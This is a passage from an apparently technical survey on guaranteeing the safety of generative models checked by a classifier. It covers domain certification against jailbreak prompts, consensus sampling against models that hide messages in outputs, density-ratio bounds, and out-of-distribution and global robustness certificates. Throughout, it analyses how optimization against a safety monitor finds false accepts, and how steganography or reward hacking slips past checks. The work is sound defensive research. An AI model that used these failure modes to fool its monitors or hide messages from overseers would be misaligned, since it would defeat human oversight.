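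Real training only approximates this ideal policy. Some of the image generators described earlier lost most of their variety, which means a few kinds of picture became far more likely than the formula allows. A company that wants the density-ratio bound has to enforce it on the outputs themselves.

### Domain certification

Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs*, enforce a limit of this kind on a chatbot's replies. They want a chatbot to keep to its subject, so that a health adviser won't explain tax fraud even to a user who searches for a prompt that breaks it. Their method, VALID, needs a capable language model $L$ and a small guide model $G$, trained only on text about the permitted subject. The guide doesn't receive the user's prompt, so no prompt can manipulate it directly. For a prompt $x$, the system works as follows:

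1. $L$ writes a reply $y$ of $N$ tokens.
2. The system computes $L(y|x)$, the probability that $L$ gives this reply, and $G(y)$, the probability that the guide gives it.
3. It delivers the reply if $\log_2\frac{L(y|x)}{G(y)} \le kN$.
4. Otherwise it tries again. After $T$ failed attempts it declines to answer.

The combined system $M$ then satisfies, for every prompt,

$$M(y|x) \;\le\; 2^{kN}\cdot T\cdot G(y).$$

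The proof starts with a single attempt, which produces $y$ with probability $L(y|x)$. If that probability exceeds $2^{kN}G(y)$, the rule rejects the reply. One attempt therefore delivers $y$ with probability at most $2^{kN}G(y)$, and $T$ attempts deliver it with probability at most $T \cdot 2^{kN}G(y)$. An attacker's prompt that makes $L$ more likely to write the forbidden reply also raises the ratio $L(y|x)/G(y)$, and once the ratio exceeds $2^{kN}$, the system stops delivering that reply.

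The allowance grows with the length of the reply because the ratio does. If $L$ gives each token twice the probability that the guide does, the ratio doubles with every token, and a fixed limit would reject nearly all long replies.

Emde and colleagues tested the method on Shakespeare's plays, computer science news and medical questions. The main models had 2 to 8 billion parameters and the guides 34 to 184 million. The off-topic texts included film reviews, an old Bible and questions on topics such as geography. With $k$ set to reject 10 percent of the on-topic texts, 95 percent of the off-topic texts had a bound below $10^{-10}$ for all three subjects. For the medical system, the median bound was about 24 orders of magnitude below the probability that $L$ gave the same text under an ordinary prompt, and the reductions were larger for the other two subjects. On the medical texts, the rule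 with $k = 5.35$ rejected 99 percent of the off-topic texts and 1 percent of the on-topic ones.

Tighter bounds make a system reject more useful answers. To keep the bound on every off-topic test reply below $10^{-5}$, the medical system had to reject 15 percent of good replies. Its score on a benchmark of medical research questions was 73.4 percent without the restriction, 66.7 percent with this bound, and 47.7 percent with a bound of $10^{-10}$. Allowing five attempts roughly halved the false rejections at many settings of $k$ and made the bound only five times weaker.

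However, each bound applies to one exact reply, while the company cares about the total probability of all harmful replies. Suppose a 100-token guide to tax fraud has two possible wordings at each of 40 positions, which gives about $10^{12}$ versions. If each version has a bound of $10^{-10}$, the bounds add up to about 100, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1. Emde and colleagues acknowledge that the sum over all forbidden replies is intractable, and instead certify the worst single reply in a test set.

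Write $\mathbb{F}_N$ for the forbidden replies of length $N$. The summed bound is

$$M(\mathbb{F}_N|x) \;\le\; 2^{kN}\cdot T\cdot G(\mathbb{F}_N),$$

which is empty unless the guide gives these replies a total probability below $2^{-kN}/T$. For $k = 5.35$, $N = 100$ and one attempt, the guide's chance of writing any forbidden reply of that length would have to be below $10^{-161}$. No sampling could confirm such a figure, and it is hard to believe. The guide might slip off its subject once, near the start, and then continue from there.

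The guide also captures little of a sentence's meaning. Emde and colleagues expect it to miss the difference between similar sentences with opposite meanings, so they think the method probably can't align a model. Because the guide doesn't receive the prompt, it can also accept "once a year", a sensible answer about tax reports, as a reply to a question about showering.

Changing the guide gives a bound that does add up. The company can use the saved copy $\pi_0$, with the user's prompt, as the guide and reject any output whose density ratio exceeds a fixed $C$. By the same proof, the system delivers false accepts with probability at most $TC\delta$. With $C = 1{,}000$, it would block the outputs that the 48 percent policy made 480,000 times more likely, but none from a policy that behaved like best-of-1,000. For an image generator that removes noise in random steps, the company can compute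 the ratio for the whole sequence of steps. However, because the saved copy takes the prompt as input, a user can look for prompts on which it performs badly.

### Consensus sampling

A single base distribution may itself contain dangers that nobody can detect by looking at outputs, such as a hidden message in a picture or a planted flaw in a long program. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) replaces it with several models, only some of which need to be safe, without having to identify the safe ones. The algorithm takes $k$ models, the number $s$ assumed to be safe, and a limit of $R$ rounds.

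In each round, the algorithm picks a model at random, draws an output $y$ from it, and computes the probability that every model gives to $y$. It accepts $y$ with probability

$$\frac{\text{average of the } s \text{ smallest probabilities}}{\text{average of all } k \text{ probabilities}}.$$

If no round succeeds, it abstains. A steganographic model, one that hides messages in its outputs, gives its own encoded picture a far higher probability than the other models do, so the fraction is small and the picture is rarely output.

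The denominator is also the probability of drawing $y$, so the two cancel, and a round outputs $y$ with probability exactly equal to the average of the $s$ smallest probabilities. That average is no larger than the average probability that the $s$ safest models assign to $y$. Over $R$ rounds, the risk is therefore at most $R$ times the average risk of the $s$ safest models, under any definition of unsafe. If those models produce harmful outputs one time in a million and $R = 10$, the risk is at most one in 100,000.

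How often the algorithm abstains depends on the overlap between the safe models, which is the sum over all outputs of the lowest probability any safe model assigns to each output. If two of three models are safe and their overlap is 0.2, the algorithm abstains with probability at most $0.9^R$, where $R$ is the number of rounds. Getting this bound below 1 percent takes 44 rounds, which makes the risk factor 44 too.

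A small test used 30 prompts and three image sources. Two supplied ordinary samples from an open image generator, and the third hid a 20-digit card number in each picture. Picking a source at random would deliver a hidden number one time in three. Consensus sampling never delivered one, though with only 30 prompts its true failure rate could still be as high as 12 percent. Its abstention rate fell from 37 percent at $R = 1$ to zero at $R = 4$. Kalai and colleagues call the test deliberately simple. The third source gave probability one to its own encoded version of each picture and zero to everything else, which makes a hidden message easy to reject. They warn that even harmless language models may overlap very little, and that the overlap can shrink exponentially with reply length. Hidden information can also leak bit by bit over repeated calls. *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025)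 calls the method's control over risk partial, and proposes a version that tracks acceptance probabilities after failed rounds to identify the unsafe models.

If the company trained three generators against its classifier and let them vote, all three would probably learn to exploit the same false accepts, and the assumption of $s$ safe models would fail. It could instead pair the trained generator with its saved copy and set $s = 1$, which limits false accepts to $R\delta$. Each round would deliver $y$ with the smaller of the two models' probabilities for it. But a policy like best-of-1,000 overlaps with its base by only about 0.8 percent, so with $R = 100$ the system would abstain about 45 percent of the time.

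### The cost of a small δ and a small ratio

All the bounds against the saved copy depend on $\delta$, and measuring a very small $\delta$ takes many labels. To show with 95 percent confidence that it is below one in a million, people must check about three million outputs and find no false accepts. At ten seconds each, that takes more than 8,000 hours. Ten thousand labels with no false accepts show only that $\delta$ is below 0.0003, and best-of-1,000 could then deliver up to 30 percent false accepts. The estimate excludes harm that people can't recognise.

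The measurement of $\delta$ also averages over prompts. Suppose one prompt in 10,000 makes the base generator produce false accepts 1 percent of the time. That prompt adds only one in a million to $\delta$, but a user who sends only that prompt gets false accepts 1 percent of the time before any optimization. With a ratio of 1,000, the bound on that user's rate is 10, which is uninformative because a rate cannot exceed 1.

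Even a valid bound can permit a lot of harm. If the bound is 0.001, a service that delivers a million pictures a day may deliver a thousand false accepts a day. Lowering $n$ or $C$ reduces this number, and the first reductions sacrifice little quality, as measured by the score used for selection. Beirami and colleagues show that the output of best-of-$n$ beats a fresh base output, by that score, in at most $n/(n+1)$ of comparisons. That limit is 91 percent for $n = 10$ and 99.9 percent for $n = 1{,}000$, but the bound on false accepts is a hundred times larger for $n = 1{,}000$.

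Limiting the density ratio to $C$ restricts good outputs as well as bad ones. If a share $g$ of the base outputs are as good as the company wants, the trained policy can produce such outputs at most $Cg$ of the time. Suppose one in a million base outputs is a false accept. When $g$ is 1 percent, a ratio of 50 allows half of all outputs to be good and keeps false accepts to at most one in 20,000. When $g$ is also one in a million, allowing half of all outputs to be good requires a ratio of 500,000, which allows half to be false accepts too. The method therefore works when the base generator already produces what the company wants far more often than it produces false accepts. A company that trains its generator to make pictures the base would almost never make has to permit ratios too large for the bound to usefully limit false accepts.

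## Guarantees that hold far from the training data

Requiring a small density ratio is too strict for a company that wants pictures its saved copy almost never makes. Such a company depends on how the classifier scores pictures unlike any it was trained on. Training shapes the scores at the training pictures and, indirectly, close to them. Further away, the scores are whatever the network's formula happens to give. For one very common kind of network, moving far enough from the training data in almost any direction makes the classifier nearly certain of its answer.

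### Why a ReLU network becomes certain far from its data

A classifier usually turns its scores $f_1,\dots,f_K$ into probabilities with the softmax function, which gives class $k$ the probability $e^{f_k}/\sum_r e^{f_r}$. The highest of these probabilities is the classifier's confidence. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that for almost every input $x$ there is a class $k$ with

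$$\lim_{\alpha\to\infty} \frac{e^{f_k(\alpha x)}}{\sum_r e^{f_r(\alpha x)}} = 1.$$

As we move in a straight line from the origin through $x$ and beyond, the network's confidence tends to 1. The theorem covers networks with ReLU or leaky ReLU activations, including convolutional and residual ones. These networks are linear within each of finitely many regions, and the theorem requires that no two classes have identical weights in any region. Hein and colleagues consider this a very weak condition.

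The proof uses the same growing margins that produce large certified radii far from the data. Each region is convex, so a straight line never re-enters a region it has left and eventually stays in one region. There, unless two classes tie exactly, the lead of the winning class $k$ over every rival $l$ grows without limit. The confidence equals $1/(1+\sum_{l\ne k} e^{-\text{lead over } l})$, so it tends to 1.

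A tiny network shows the effect. It has a single input $x$, and all its training data lie between 0 and 2. The score for "unsafe" is always 0, and the score for "safe" is

$$s(x) = 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - 1.5\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-2) - 1.$$

| Input $x$ | Lead of "safe" | Probability of "safe" |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 50% |
| 2 | 3 | 95.3% |
| 10 | 7 | 99.91% |
| 20 | 12 | 99.9994% |

The training data stops at 2, but the network is far more confident at 20 than at any training point. To the left of 0, both ReLU terms are zero, so the logit for "unsafe" is always 1 higher, which gives it a probability of 73 percent. The two classes have identical weights there (all zero), which is the case the theorem excludes.

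Rejecting low-confidence inputs can't catch these errors, because the classifier's confidence in them is high. Dividing all the scores by a constant, a common way to soften overconfident predictions, only means the classifier reaches the same confidence farther from the training data. If a policy's outputs are numbers with no upper limit, it can raise its reward just by scaling them up along any line where "safe" scores highest.

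The theorem doesn't directly apply to images, because the line soon leaves the range of valid pixel values. Hein and colleagues tested how much of the effect remains by scaling up images of random noise until the classifier reached 99.9 percent confidence. For a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, the median factor was 8.1, which put the images far outside the valid range. After they moved each image back to the nearest valid one, 99.9 percent of the results still had a confidence above 95 percent. The same classifier had an average confidence of 95 percent on CIFAR-10 test images and 80 percent on images of house numbers, which belong to none of its classes.

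The theorem also doesn't cover most text classifiers, because attention isn't piecewise linear and replies of limited length form a finite set. But reward models for text can have a similar fault, as shown by the gibberish that outscored good answers.

Hein and colleagues tried to remove the fault by retraining the network. They added noise images to the training set, searched near each one for the change that raised confidence most, and penalized the resulting confidence. On CIFAR-10, average confidence on this optimized noise fell from 100 to 11 percent, with no loss of accuracy. Average confidence on photographs from CIFAR-100, which show other kinds of objects, stayed at 76 percent. The theorem still applies because the retrained network is also a ReLU network, and scaling noise by a median factor of 45 again produced nearly full confidence.

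### A classifier whose confidence provably falls

A guarantee requires a different architecture. Meinke and Hein (2019), in *Towards Neural Networks That Provably Know When They Don't Know*, combine an ordinary classifier with two density models. One density, $p_{\text{in}}(x)$, describes pictures like the classifier's training data, and the other, $p_{\text{out}}(x)$, describes pictures in general. With $M$ classes and equal weight on both, the combined probability of class $y$ is

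$$p(y|x) = \frac{p_{\text{in}}(x)\,c(y|x) + p_{\text{out}}(x)\,\tfrac1M}{p_{\text{in}}(x) + p_{\text{out}}(x)},$$

where $c(y|x)$ is the ordinary classifier's probability. For familiar pictures, the ordinary classifier dominates. For unfamiliar ones, the result approaches $1/M$ for every class, which is called uniform confidence.

The bound follows from the fact that $c(y|x)$ can't exceed 1. Writing $\rho = p_{\text{in}}(x)/p_{\text{out}}(x)$, we get

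$$p(y|x) \le \frac1M\cdot\frac{1+M\rho}{1+\rho}.$$

Both densities are mixtures of 100 Gaussians, and Meinke and Hein make every Gaussian in $p_{\text{out}}$ wider than every Gaussian in $p_{\text{in}}$. A wider Gaussian falls off more slowly, so $\rho$ tends to zero far from the data. For example, suppose $p_{\text{in}}$ and $p_{\text{out}}$ are single one-dimensional Gaussians centred at 0, with standard deviations 1 and 2. At a distance of 4, $\rho$ is about 0.005, and with two classes the confidence can't exceed 50.3 percent, however certain the ordinary classifier is.

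This bound holds for every input, so it also holds for every output of a trained policy. If the company accepts a picture only when the combined probability of "safe" is at least 90 percent, the formula requires $\rho \ge 4$. The familiar model must then assign any accepted picture at least four times the density that the general model assigns it, no matter how the company trained its generator.

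A safety classifier needs harmful pictures in its training data to learn what they look like. Harmful pictures therefore count as familiar, and the bound allows the classifier's confidence on them to be close to 1. The guarantee keeps the generator out of regions far from the training data, but the classifier can still wrongly accept harmful pictures near that data.

Meinke and Hein also bound the confidence over a whole ball. For each of 200 pictures of random noise, they computed the largest surrounding ball in which no class's probability could exceed 1.1 times the uniform value (11 percent for ten classes). They then searched the same balls for pictures on which other classifiers were more confident than on a typical test picture. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier, they found such a picture in every ball. The combined classifier misclassified 5.8 percent of test pictures, and the ordinary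 one 5.6 percent.

The combined classifier also gave 529 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test pictures a confidence below 11 percent. A system that rejected every picture below that level would reject about 5 percent of the pictures it was built to classify.

### Certificates around unfamiliar pictures

Random noise is an easy case because it looks nothing like a photograph. Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein (2020) point out in *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data* that the density method gives no meaningful guarantee for pictures similar to the training data. This matters for the company because its generator makes realistic pictures.

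GOOD uses interval bound propagation to compute an upper limit on the classifier's confidence within a small $\ell_\infty$ ball around an unfamiliar picture. During training, it lowers this limit for millions of varied photographs. For a test picture of a chimpanzee, which belongs to none of CIFAR-10's ten classes, GOOD guarantees that the confidence in any class is at most 22.7 percent throughout the ball.

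Bitterwolf and colleagues compare random pairs of one familiar and one unfamiliar picture. The guaranteed score is the share of pairs in which the classifier's confidence on the familiar picture exceeds the certified limit on its confidence anywhere in the ball around the unfamiliar one. For a classifier of house numbers with balls of radius 0.03, this share was 97 to 99 percent against three collections of photographs. For CIFAR-10 with radius 0.01, the strictest version of GOOD reached only 54 to 61 percent. It also ranked only 70 to 76 percent of pairs of unaltered pictures correctly, compared with 84 to 89 percent for an ordinary classifier.

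Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, avoid most of this loss by separating the two jobs. Their system, ProoD, has a small certified network that estimates the probability $q(x)$ that a picture is familiar, and a separate classifier of any design. The combined probability is

$$p(y|x) = q(x)\,c(y|x) + \frac{1-q(x)}{K},$$

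with $K$ classes. Since $c(y|x)\le 1$, an upper limit on $q$ over a ball gives an upper limit on the confidence there, so only the small network needs certification. With two classes, the combined probability of "safe" is at most $\tfrac12 + \tfrac12 q(x)$. If the company requires 90 percent, it rejects every picture in any ball where $q$ stays below 0.8.

Meinke and colleagues also put the far-field effect to use in ProoD by forcing all the weights in the small network's last layer to be negative. The values entering that layer have passed through a ReLU, so they can't be negative, and along almost any line they grow without limit. Because the weights are negative, the familiarity score keeps falling as these values grow, so $q$ tends to 0 and the confidence tends to uniform.

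On a version of ImageNet restricted to nine types of animal, ProoD classified 97.3 percent of test pictures correctly, about the same as an uncertified classifier trained on the same unfamiliar pictures. The table shows how well it separated the animals from other subjects.

| Unfamiliar pictures | Pairs in the right order | Guaranteed within radius 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Flowers | 96.9% | 57.5% |
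| Aircraft | 99.8% | 67.4% |
| Cars | 99.9% | 65.7% |

A radius of 0.01 allows each pixel value to change by about two and a half brightness steps, so these certificates have the same limited reach as those at the anchors. They prove that tiny changes to a given unfamiliar picture can't make the classifier confident, but the generator can make an entirely different unfamiliar picture. The engineer can compute an upper bound on confidence for that picture too, but nothing ensures that the bound will be low. ProoD's other guarantee concerns confidence in the limit of infinite distance, which valid pictures never approach.

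Comparing pairs also doesn't show how a method performs at a single fixed threshold, which a working system needs. A natural choice is the threshold that lets 95 percent of familiar pictures through. Meinke and colleagues report that no current method, including theirs, could guarantee a useful limit on the share of manipulated unfamiliar pictures that pass it.

### Uniform confidence only helps if the system rejects by default

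Lowering the confidence doesn't change which class gets the highest probability. If the ordinary classifier rates "safe" as more likely, so does the combined one, even if the probability is only 50.1 percent. A company that accepts every picture rated more likely safe than unsafe would therefore accept the same pictures as before. To benefit from these methods, it has to set its threshold for acceptance well above one half.

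This rule also rejects good pictures. The classifier gives uniform confidence to a picture in a style unlike anything in its training data, whether the picture is harmful or harmless. The company in this section wants pictures that its old generator almost never made, so the rule rejects many of them unless the training data includes similar ones. The company can have people label some of the rejected pictures and retrain the classifier on them, but the old certificates don't apply to the retrained network.

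Once the combined probability is the reward, the generator is also rewarded for pictures that score as familiar. ProoD's familiarity network is a learned model that makes errors, so training can find unfamiliar pictures that the network wrongly scores as familiar. The density models' weakness is easier to predict. A Gaussian is densest at its centre, which for a group of photographs is roughly their average, a blurred picture that resembles none of them. The generator could therefore get a high familiarity score by producing blurs.

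### Robustness at every confident input

Global robustness extends local certificates to the whole input space. The simplest definition would require the label to stay constant within a distance $r$ of every input. Only a classifier that gives every input the same label could satisfy this, because any other classifier has inputs closer than $r$ to its decision boundary.

Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen (2024), in *Verification of Neural Networks’ Global Robustness*, therefore restrict the requirement to confident inputs, measuring confidence by the margin rather than by a softmax probability. A classifier is $\delta$-globally robust for a class if no allowed change alters the label of any input that the classifier assigns to that class with a margin of at least $\delta$. They seek the smallest such $\delta$.

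The VHAGaR verifier encodes two copies of the network as one optimization problem, one copy for an input and one for its altered version. It then searches for the most confident input whose label an allowed change can flip. $\delta$ must be larger than the margin of every such input it finds. The solver also proves that no flippable input exists above some higher margin. The two bounds move closer together until they meet or the solver reaches its time limit, which was three hours in the experiments.

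The networks had between 20 and 2,077 neurons. The table gives results for three classifiers of handwritten digits, averaged over pairs of digits. All margins are percentages of the largest margin the network can reach on any input.

| Neurons | Allowed change | Smallest margin with a guarantee | Largest margin in the dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.05 per pixel | 57–58% | 73% |
| 100 | 0.1 per pixel | 80–81% | 73% |
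| 550 | 0.05 per pixel | 23–44% | 30% |
| 550 | 0.1 per pixel | 49–59% | 30% |
| 2,077 | 0.05 per pixel | 25% | 42% |
| 2,077 | rotation by 10 degrees | 79% | 42% |

A guarantee is useful only if real pictures have margins large enough to qualify. For the 100-neuron network, a guarantee against changes of 0.1 per pixel requires a margin of about 80 percent, but even the most confidently classified picture in the dataset reaches only 73 percent on average, so the guarantee is true but applies to hardly any real digit. For the largest network, a guarantee against changes of 0.05 per pixel requires only 25 percent, so the more confidently classified digits qualify.

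Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen also estimated the bound by testing 70,000 pictures from the dataset. For the largest network and changes of 0.05 per pixel, the largest confidence margin among pictures whose classification could be flipped was 12 percent. The true bound is about 25 percent, so some inputs outside the dataset have about twice that margin and can still be flipped. An optimizer might find such inputs even though ordinary testing missed them.

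VHAGaR's guarantee covers every input, including noise, so a policy trained against the classifier can't produce an input outside it. However, 2,077 neurons is tiny for an image classifier, and verifying one of practical size this way isn't currently feasible.

Networks with a built-in Lipschitz bound provide global robustness at practical sizes, because the minimum margin needed to certify a given radius is the same at every input and can be found without a search. Brau and colleagues describe signed distance classifiers, whose score is designed to equal the distance to the decision boundary, so the certificate gives the exact distance to the nearest label change.

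A Lipschitz bound doesn't prevent false certainty far from the data. The far-field theorem also applies to Lipschitz networks with ReLU activations, and the bound only limits how fast the margin can grow. If a classifier has one score and a Lipschitz constant of 1, the score can change by up to 39 between a photograph and the slightly brighter copy described earlier. The bound barely restricts the score over that distance, since a score only 1 above the threshold gives a certified radius of 1.

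For the company, global robustness works like the certificate filter, with one minimum margin computed for all inputs, so training can produce harmful pictures that pass it in the same way. Global robustness also doesn't guarantee that the labels are right, since swapping the two labels of a globally robust classifier leaves every margin and certified radius unchanged.

### A guarantee from random samples

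Blohm, Indri and colleagues (2025), in *Probably Approximately Global Robustness Certification*, give up covering every input, which lets them handle much larger networks. Their procedure works as follows:

1. Draw a random sample of pictures from the distribution the classifier will face.
2. For each picture, record the classifier's confidence and the distance to the nearest label change, as found by any local method.
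3. For each confidence level $\kappa$, take the smallest distance among the sampled pictures with at least that confidence, and call it $m(\kappa)$.

With probability at least $1-\eta$ over the draw of the sample, the following then holds for every confidence level that enough pictures reach:

$$\Pr\bigl(\text{distance} < m(\kappa) \,\big|\, \text{confidence} \ge \kappa\bigr) < \frac{\varepsilon}{p_{\min}}.$$

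Here $p_{\min}$ is the smallest share of pictures that must reach the level $\kappa$, and $\varepsilon$ determines the sample size. The required number of pictures $n$ is the smallest one satisfying

$$n \ge \frac{2}{\varepsilon\ln 2}\left(\ln\frac{2}{\eta} + 2\ln(2n) - \ln\bigl(1-e^{-n\varepsilon/8}\bigr)\right).$$

This formula does not include the number of pixels or the size of the network. The procedure reduces each picture to two numbers, which we can plot as a point in a plane. For a given confidence and distance, the pictures that would break the guarantee fill one corner of that plane. These corner regions are simple enough that a moderately large sample is likely to include a picture from every region with probability at least $\varepsilon$. Such a sample is called an ε-net, and any corner region that contains none of its pictures has probability below $\varepsilon$.

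With $\varepsilon = 0.0001$, $p_{\min} = 0.01$ and $\eta = 0.01$, the formula requires 989,534 pictures, and the guarantee limits exceptions to 1 percent of the confident pictures. If the engineer fixed one confidence level and one distance in advance, about 46,000 pictures without a counterexample would show that the corresponding region has a probability below 0.0001. The larger sample covers all combinations of confidence level and distance at once, so the engineer can choose the threshold afterwards.

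Blohm and colleagues applied the method to networks with up to 9.5 million parameters. In 211 of 230 runs, the test pictures were consistent with the guarantee at every confidence level. They attribute some of the exceptions to imperfect sampling, because they had to imitate new pictures by adding noise to existing ones.

The guarantee's meaning depends on the local method in step 2. For the large networks, Blohm and colleagues used an attack, which finds a nearby label change but can miss a closer one. The result so obtained limits how often this attack succeeds within a given distance, and a stronger attack might succeed more often. For smaller networks, they used a sound verifier on 31,635 pictures, with a weaker limit of 5 percent.

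The sampling guarantee assumes that future pictures come from the same distribution as the sample, and training the generator changes that distribution. Blohm and colleagues quantify how much change the guarantee tolerates. Let $\Lambda$ be the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the old and the new distribution give to any one set of pictures. The limit then becomes

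$$\frac{\varepsilon+\Lambda}{p_{\min}-\Lambda}.$$

In the setting with almost a million pictures, this expression reaches 1 at $\Lambda \approx 0.005$, and the guarantee becomes empty. Even very light optimization exceeds that limit. If the company picks the higher-scoring of every two pictures, the share of pictures that score above the old median rises from 50 to 75 percent, so the total variation distance is at least 0.25, fifty times the limit.

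The company can do better by combining this method with a limit on the density ratio. It samples from its saved generator, which gives independent pictures and needs no human labels. Suppose fewer than one in 10,000 of these pictures are exceptions, meaning that the classifier is confident about them but they are closer to a label change than $m(\kappa)$. If training or selection makes no picture more than ten times as likely, fewer than one in 1,000 delivered pictures will be exceptions, by the same argument that limits false accepts. After optimization, the classifier will probably be confident about at least half of the delivered pictures, in which case fewer than one in 500 of those can be exceptions. But this count leaves out harmful pictures that the classifier accepts with high confidence and a large radius.

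## Covering the whole set of outputs a policy can produce

A person would recognise these confidently accepted pictures as harmful. Nobody can look at every picture a generator might make, but a certificate lets a person check a whole ball of pictures by looking at one. If the engineer places the balls so that they cover everything the generator can produce, a finite number of checks could settle whether every accepted picture is safe.

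### What a full guarantee needs

Let $R$ be the reachable set, the outputs that the policy can produce. Write $f(y)$ for the classifier's label of an output $y$, and $t(y)$ for its true label, safe or unsafe. Take finitely many points $c_1,\dots,c_N$ and a radius $r$, and suppose that four premises hold:

1. Every output in $R$ lies within $r$ of some $c_i$, so the points form a cover.
2. A certificate proves that $f$ is constant within $r$ of every $c_i$.
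3. People have checked every point and found that $f(c_i) = t(c_i)$.
4. The true label is constant within $r$ of every $c_i$.

Then $f(y) = t(y)$ for every $y$ in $R$, so every accepted output is safe. For the proof, take any $y$ in $R$ and a point $c_i$ within $r$ of it. Premises 2, 3 and 4 give, in that order,

$$f(y) = f(c_i) = t(c_i) = t(y).$$

The proof doesn't use the probabilities of the outputs, so training can't undermine the result as long as the policy's outputs stay in $R$. The check in premise 3 is also exhaustive because, under the other premises, a false accept anywhere in a ball makes the centre a false accept too, which the people checking the centres would find.

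### Where the premises fail

If a generator's pictures vary continuously, premises 1 and 2 can't both hold unless the classifier accepts all of the pictures or none of them. When a picture changes gradually from accepted to rejected, its score crosses the threshold at some point. The certified radius shrinks to zero there, so finitely many certified balls can't cover the crossing.

Premise 4 does not hold at the real boundary between safe and unsafe outputs. A ball that crosses this boundary contains both safe and unsafe outputs, so the label at its centre is wrong for some of them.

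A weaker condition avoids both problems. Acceptance still implies safety if every ball in the cover is either a rejected ball, in which the classifier provably rejects everything, or a safe ball, in which everything is truly safe. An accepted output can't lie in a rejected ball, so it lies in a safe one. Certificates are then needed only for the rejected balls, and human checks only for the safe ones.

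The classifier has to reject every output in a ball that contains an unsafe one, which includes every ball on the real boundary. Balls on the classifier's threshold contain accepted outputs, so everything in them has to be safe. The guarantee is therefore possible only if the threshold lies entirely on the safe side of the real boundary, with some distance between the two. Such a classifier rejects some safe outputs, including some that may be as far as $2r$ from the nearest unsafe one.

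If the classifier must reject every output that has an unacceptable output within the certified radius, it loses few acceptable pictures at an $\ell_2$ radius of 0.5. Changes of that size are mostly invisible, and people would disagree about the borderline pictures anyway. For text, the same rule can exclude nearly all acceptable outputs. Changing one word of "Never mix bleach with ammonia" can produce the opposite advice, so a classifier certified against one-word changes would have to reject the warning too.

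People also can't fully confirm that a ball is safe. They can judge the picture at its centre and perhaps a few others, but there is no formula for harm that would extend their judgement to the rest.

### How many points an image generator needs

Suppose the generator turns $k$ random numbers, its latent variables, into a picture, and each latent lies between 0 and 1. Measure the distance between two sets of latents in the maximum norm (the $\ell_\infty$ distance). If the generator has a Lipschitz constant of 10, changing every latent by at most 0.05 moves the picture by at most 0.5. The engineer can therefore cut each latent's range into ten intervals of width 0.1 and use the picture at the centre of every cell as a covering point. With a radius of 0.5, this takes

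$$\left(\frac{10}{2\times 0.5}\right)^{k} = 10^{k} \text{ cells.}$$

Two latents need 100 cells, which one person could check in 17 minutes at ten seconds a picture. Six latents need a million cells, which would take about 2,800 hours. Ten latents would take one person more than 3,000 years of nonstop work, and 100 latents need $10^{100}$ cells.

A Lipschitz constant of 10 is also unrealistically small. Points in the unit cube are at most 1 apart in the maximum norm, so this generator's pictures could be at most 10 apart. But a photograph and its slightly brighter copy are 39 apart. A generator that can make both needs a constant of at least 39, which raises the count to $39^k$, or about $10^{159}$ for 100 latents.

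These counts are enough for any generator with the given constant, but a particular generator may need fewer. Some latents may hardly change the picture, and the engineer can use cells that are wider along those latents. Each additional latent that matters still multiplies the number of cells.

Most generators draw their latents from a normal distribution, which has no upper or lower limit, so the engineer has to leave out a small share of the probability. With 100 latents, restricting each to between −5.7 and 5.7 excludes about one picture in a million. *VeriFlow* (2024) similarly restricts verification to the more probable pictures, using a generator that can also compute how probable a picture is. When a verifier searched all possible pictures for errors in a digit classifier, it found noise, but the misclassified pictures it found among the more probable ones looked like digits.

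A language model gives every token a nonzero probability at every step, so its reachable set contains every possible string. We therefore also have to define that set by probability. If the premises hold for a set of replies with total probability $1-\eta$, the probability that the chatbot's reply is a false accept is at most $\eta$.

### Verifying the generator and the classifier together

The engineer can avoid pixel balls by treating the generator and the classifier as one network that takes latents as input and returns a score. A verifier then tries to prove that the score stays above or below the threshold for every picture generated from a region of latents. This helps because verification tools work much better with a few inputs than with thousands of pixels.

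Serrano, Sylla and Warren (2020), in *Generate and Verify Semantically Meaningful Formal Analysis of Neural Network Perception Systems*, used this approach on a network that estimates a car's distance from a lane marker. Their generator takes the car's distance and angle and draws the view as a 16-by-16-pixel picture. They divided the range of distances and angles into 400 cells and asked a solver to prove that the estimate stays within 0.25 metres of the true distance throughout each cell. In a 208-hour run, the solver proved this bound for 55 percent of the cells, found a counterexample in 14 percent, and reached no conclusion for 32 percent.

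Nobody had to label these pictures, because the true distance is one of the generator's inputs. The company's generator, however, has no input that determines whether a picture is harmful.

Adding even one more input made verification difficult. In a second experiment, Serrano and colleagues gave the generator an additional learned latent that controlled a gap in the painted line. They doubled the permitted error to 0.5 metres, but the solver still proved only 37 percent of the cells correct and found counterexamples in 36 percent. *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) also verifies driving networks over regions of a small latent space rather than over pixels.

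In *Robustness Certification of Generative Models*, Mirman, Gehr and Vechev (2020) verified much larger networks by restricting the proof to straight lines between two points in the latent space. Their generator had 74,128 neurons and produced images of faces at 64 by 64 pixels. A detector with 24,676 neurons classified the faces by 40 attributes, such as baldness.

A ReLU network bends a straight line into a chain of shorter segments. Tracking every segment exactly soon exhausts the computer's memory. Enclosing the whole chain in one convex region takes little computation but is far too loose, because that region also contains the pixel-by-pixel average of the images at the two ends, which the generator would never produce. ApproxLine, the method of Mirman and colleagues, tracks the longer segments exactly and encloses runs of short neighbouring segments in boxes.

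Each segment or box also has a weight, the share of the original line that it represents. In the worked example, a box with a weight of 0.6 lies entirely on the correct side of the classifier's boundary, while a segment with a weight of 0.4 crosses it. At least 60 percent of the pictures on the line therefore get the correct label.

For 100 pairs of celebrity photographs, ApproxLine took under 30 seconds to bound the average share of pictures that kept their attributes along the line between each pair in latent space, and the bounds were within 0.002 of each other. When a face turned from one side to the other, at least 32 of the 40 attributes provably stayed the same along the whole line. When the generator gradually added a mustache, 30 did, and the classification for "no beard" stayed the same along 83.52 to 83.53 percent of the line. These bounds are precise but cover very few pictures,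 since a line has no volume in a latent space with 32 or 64 dimensions.

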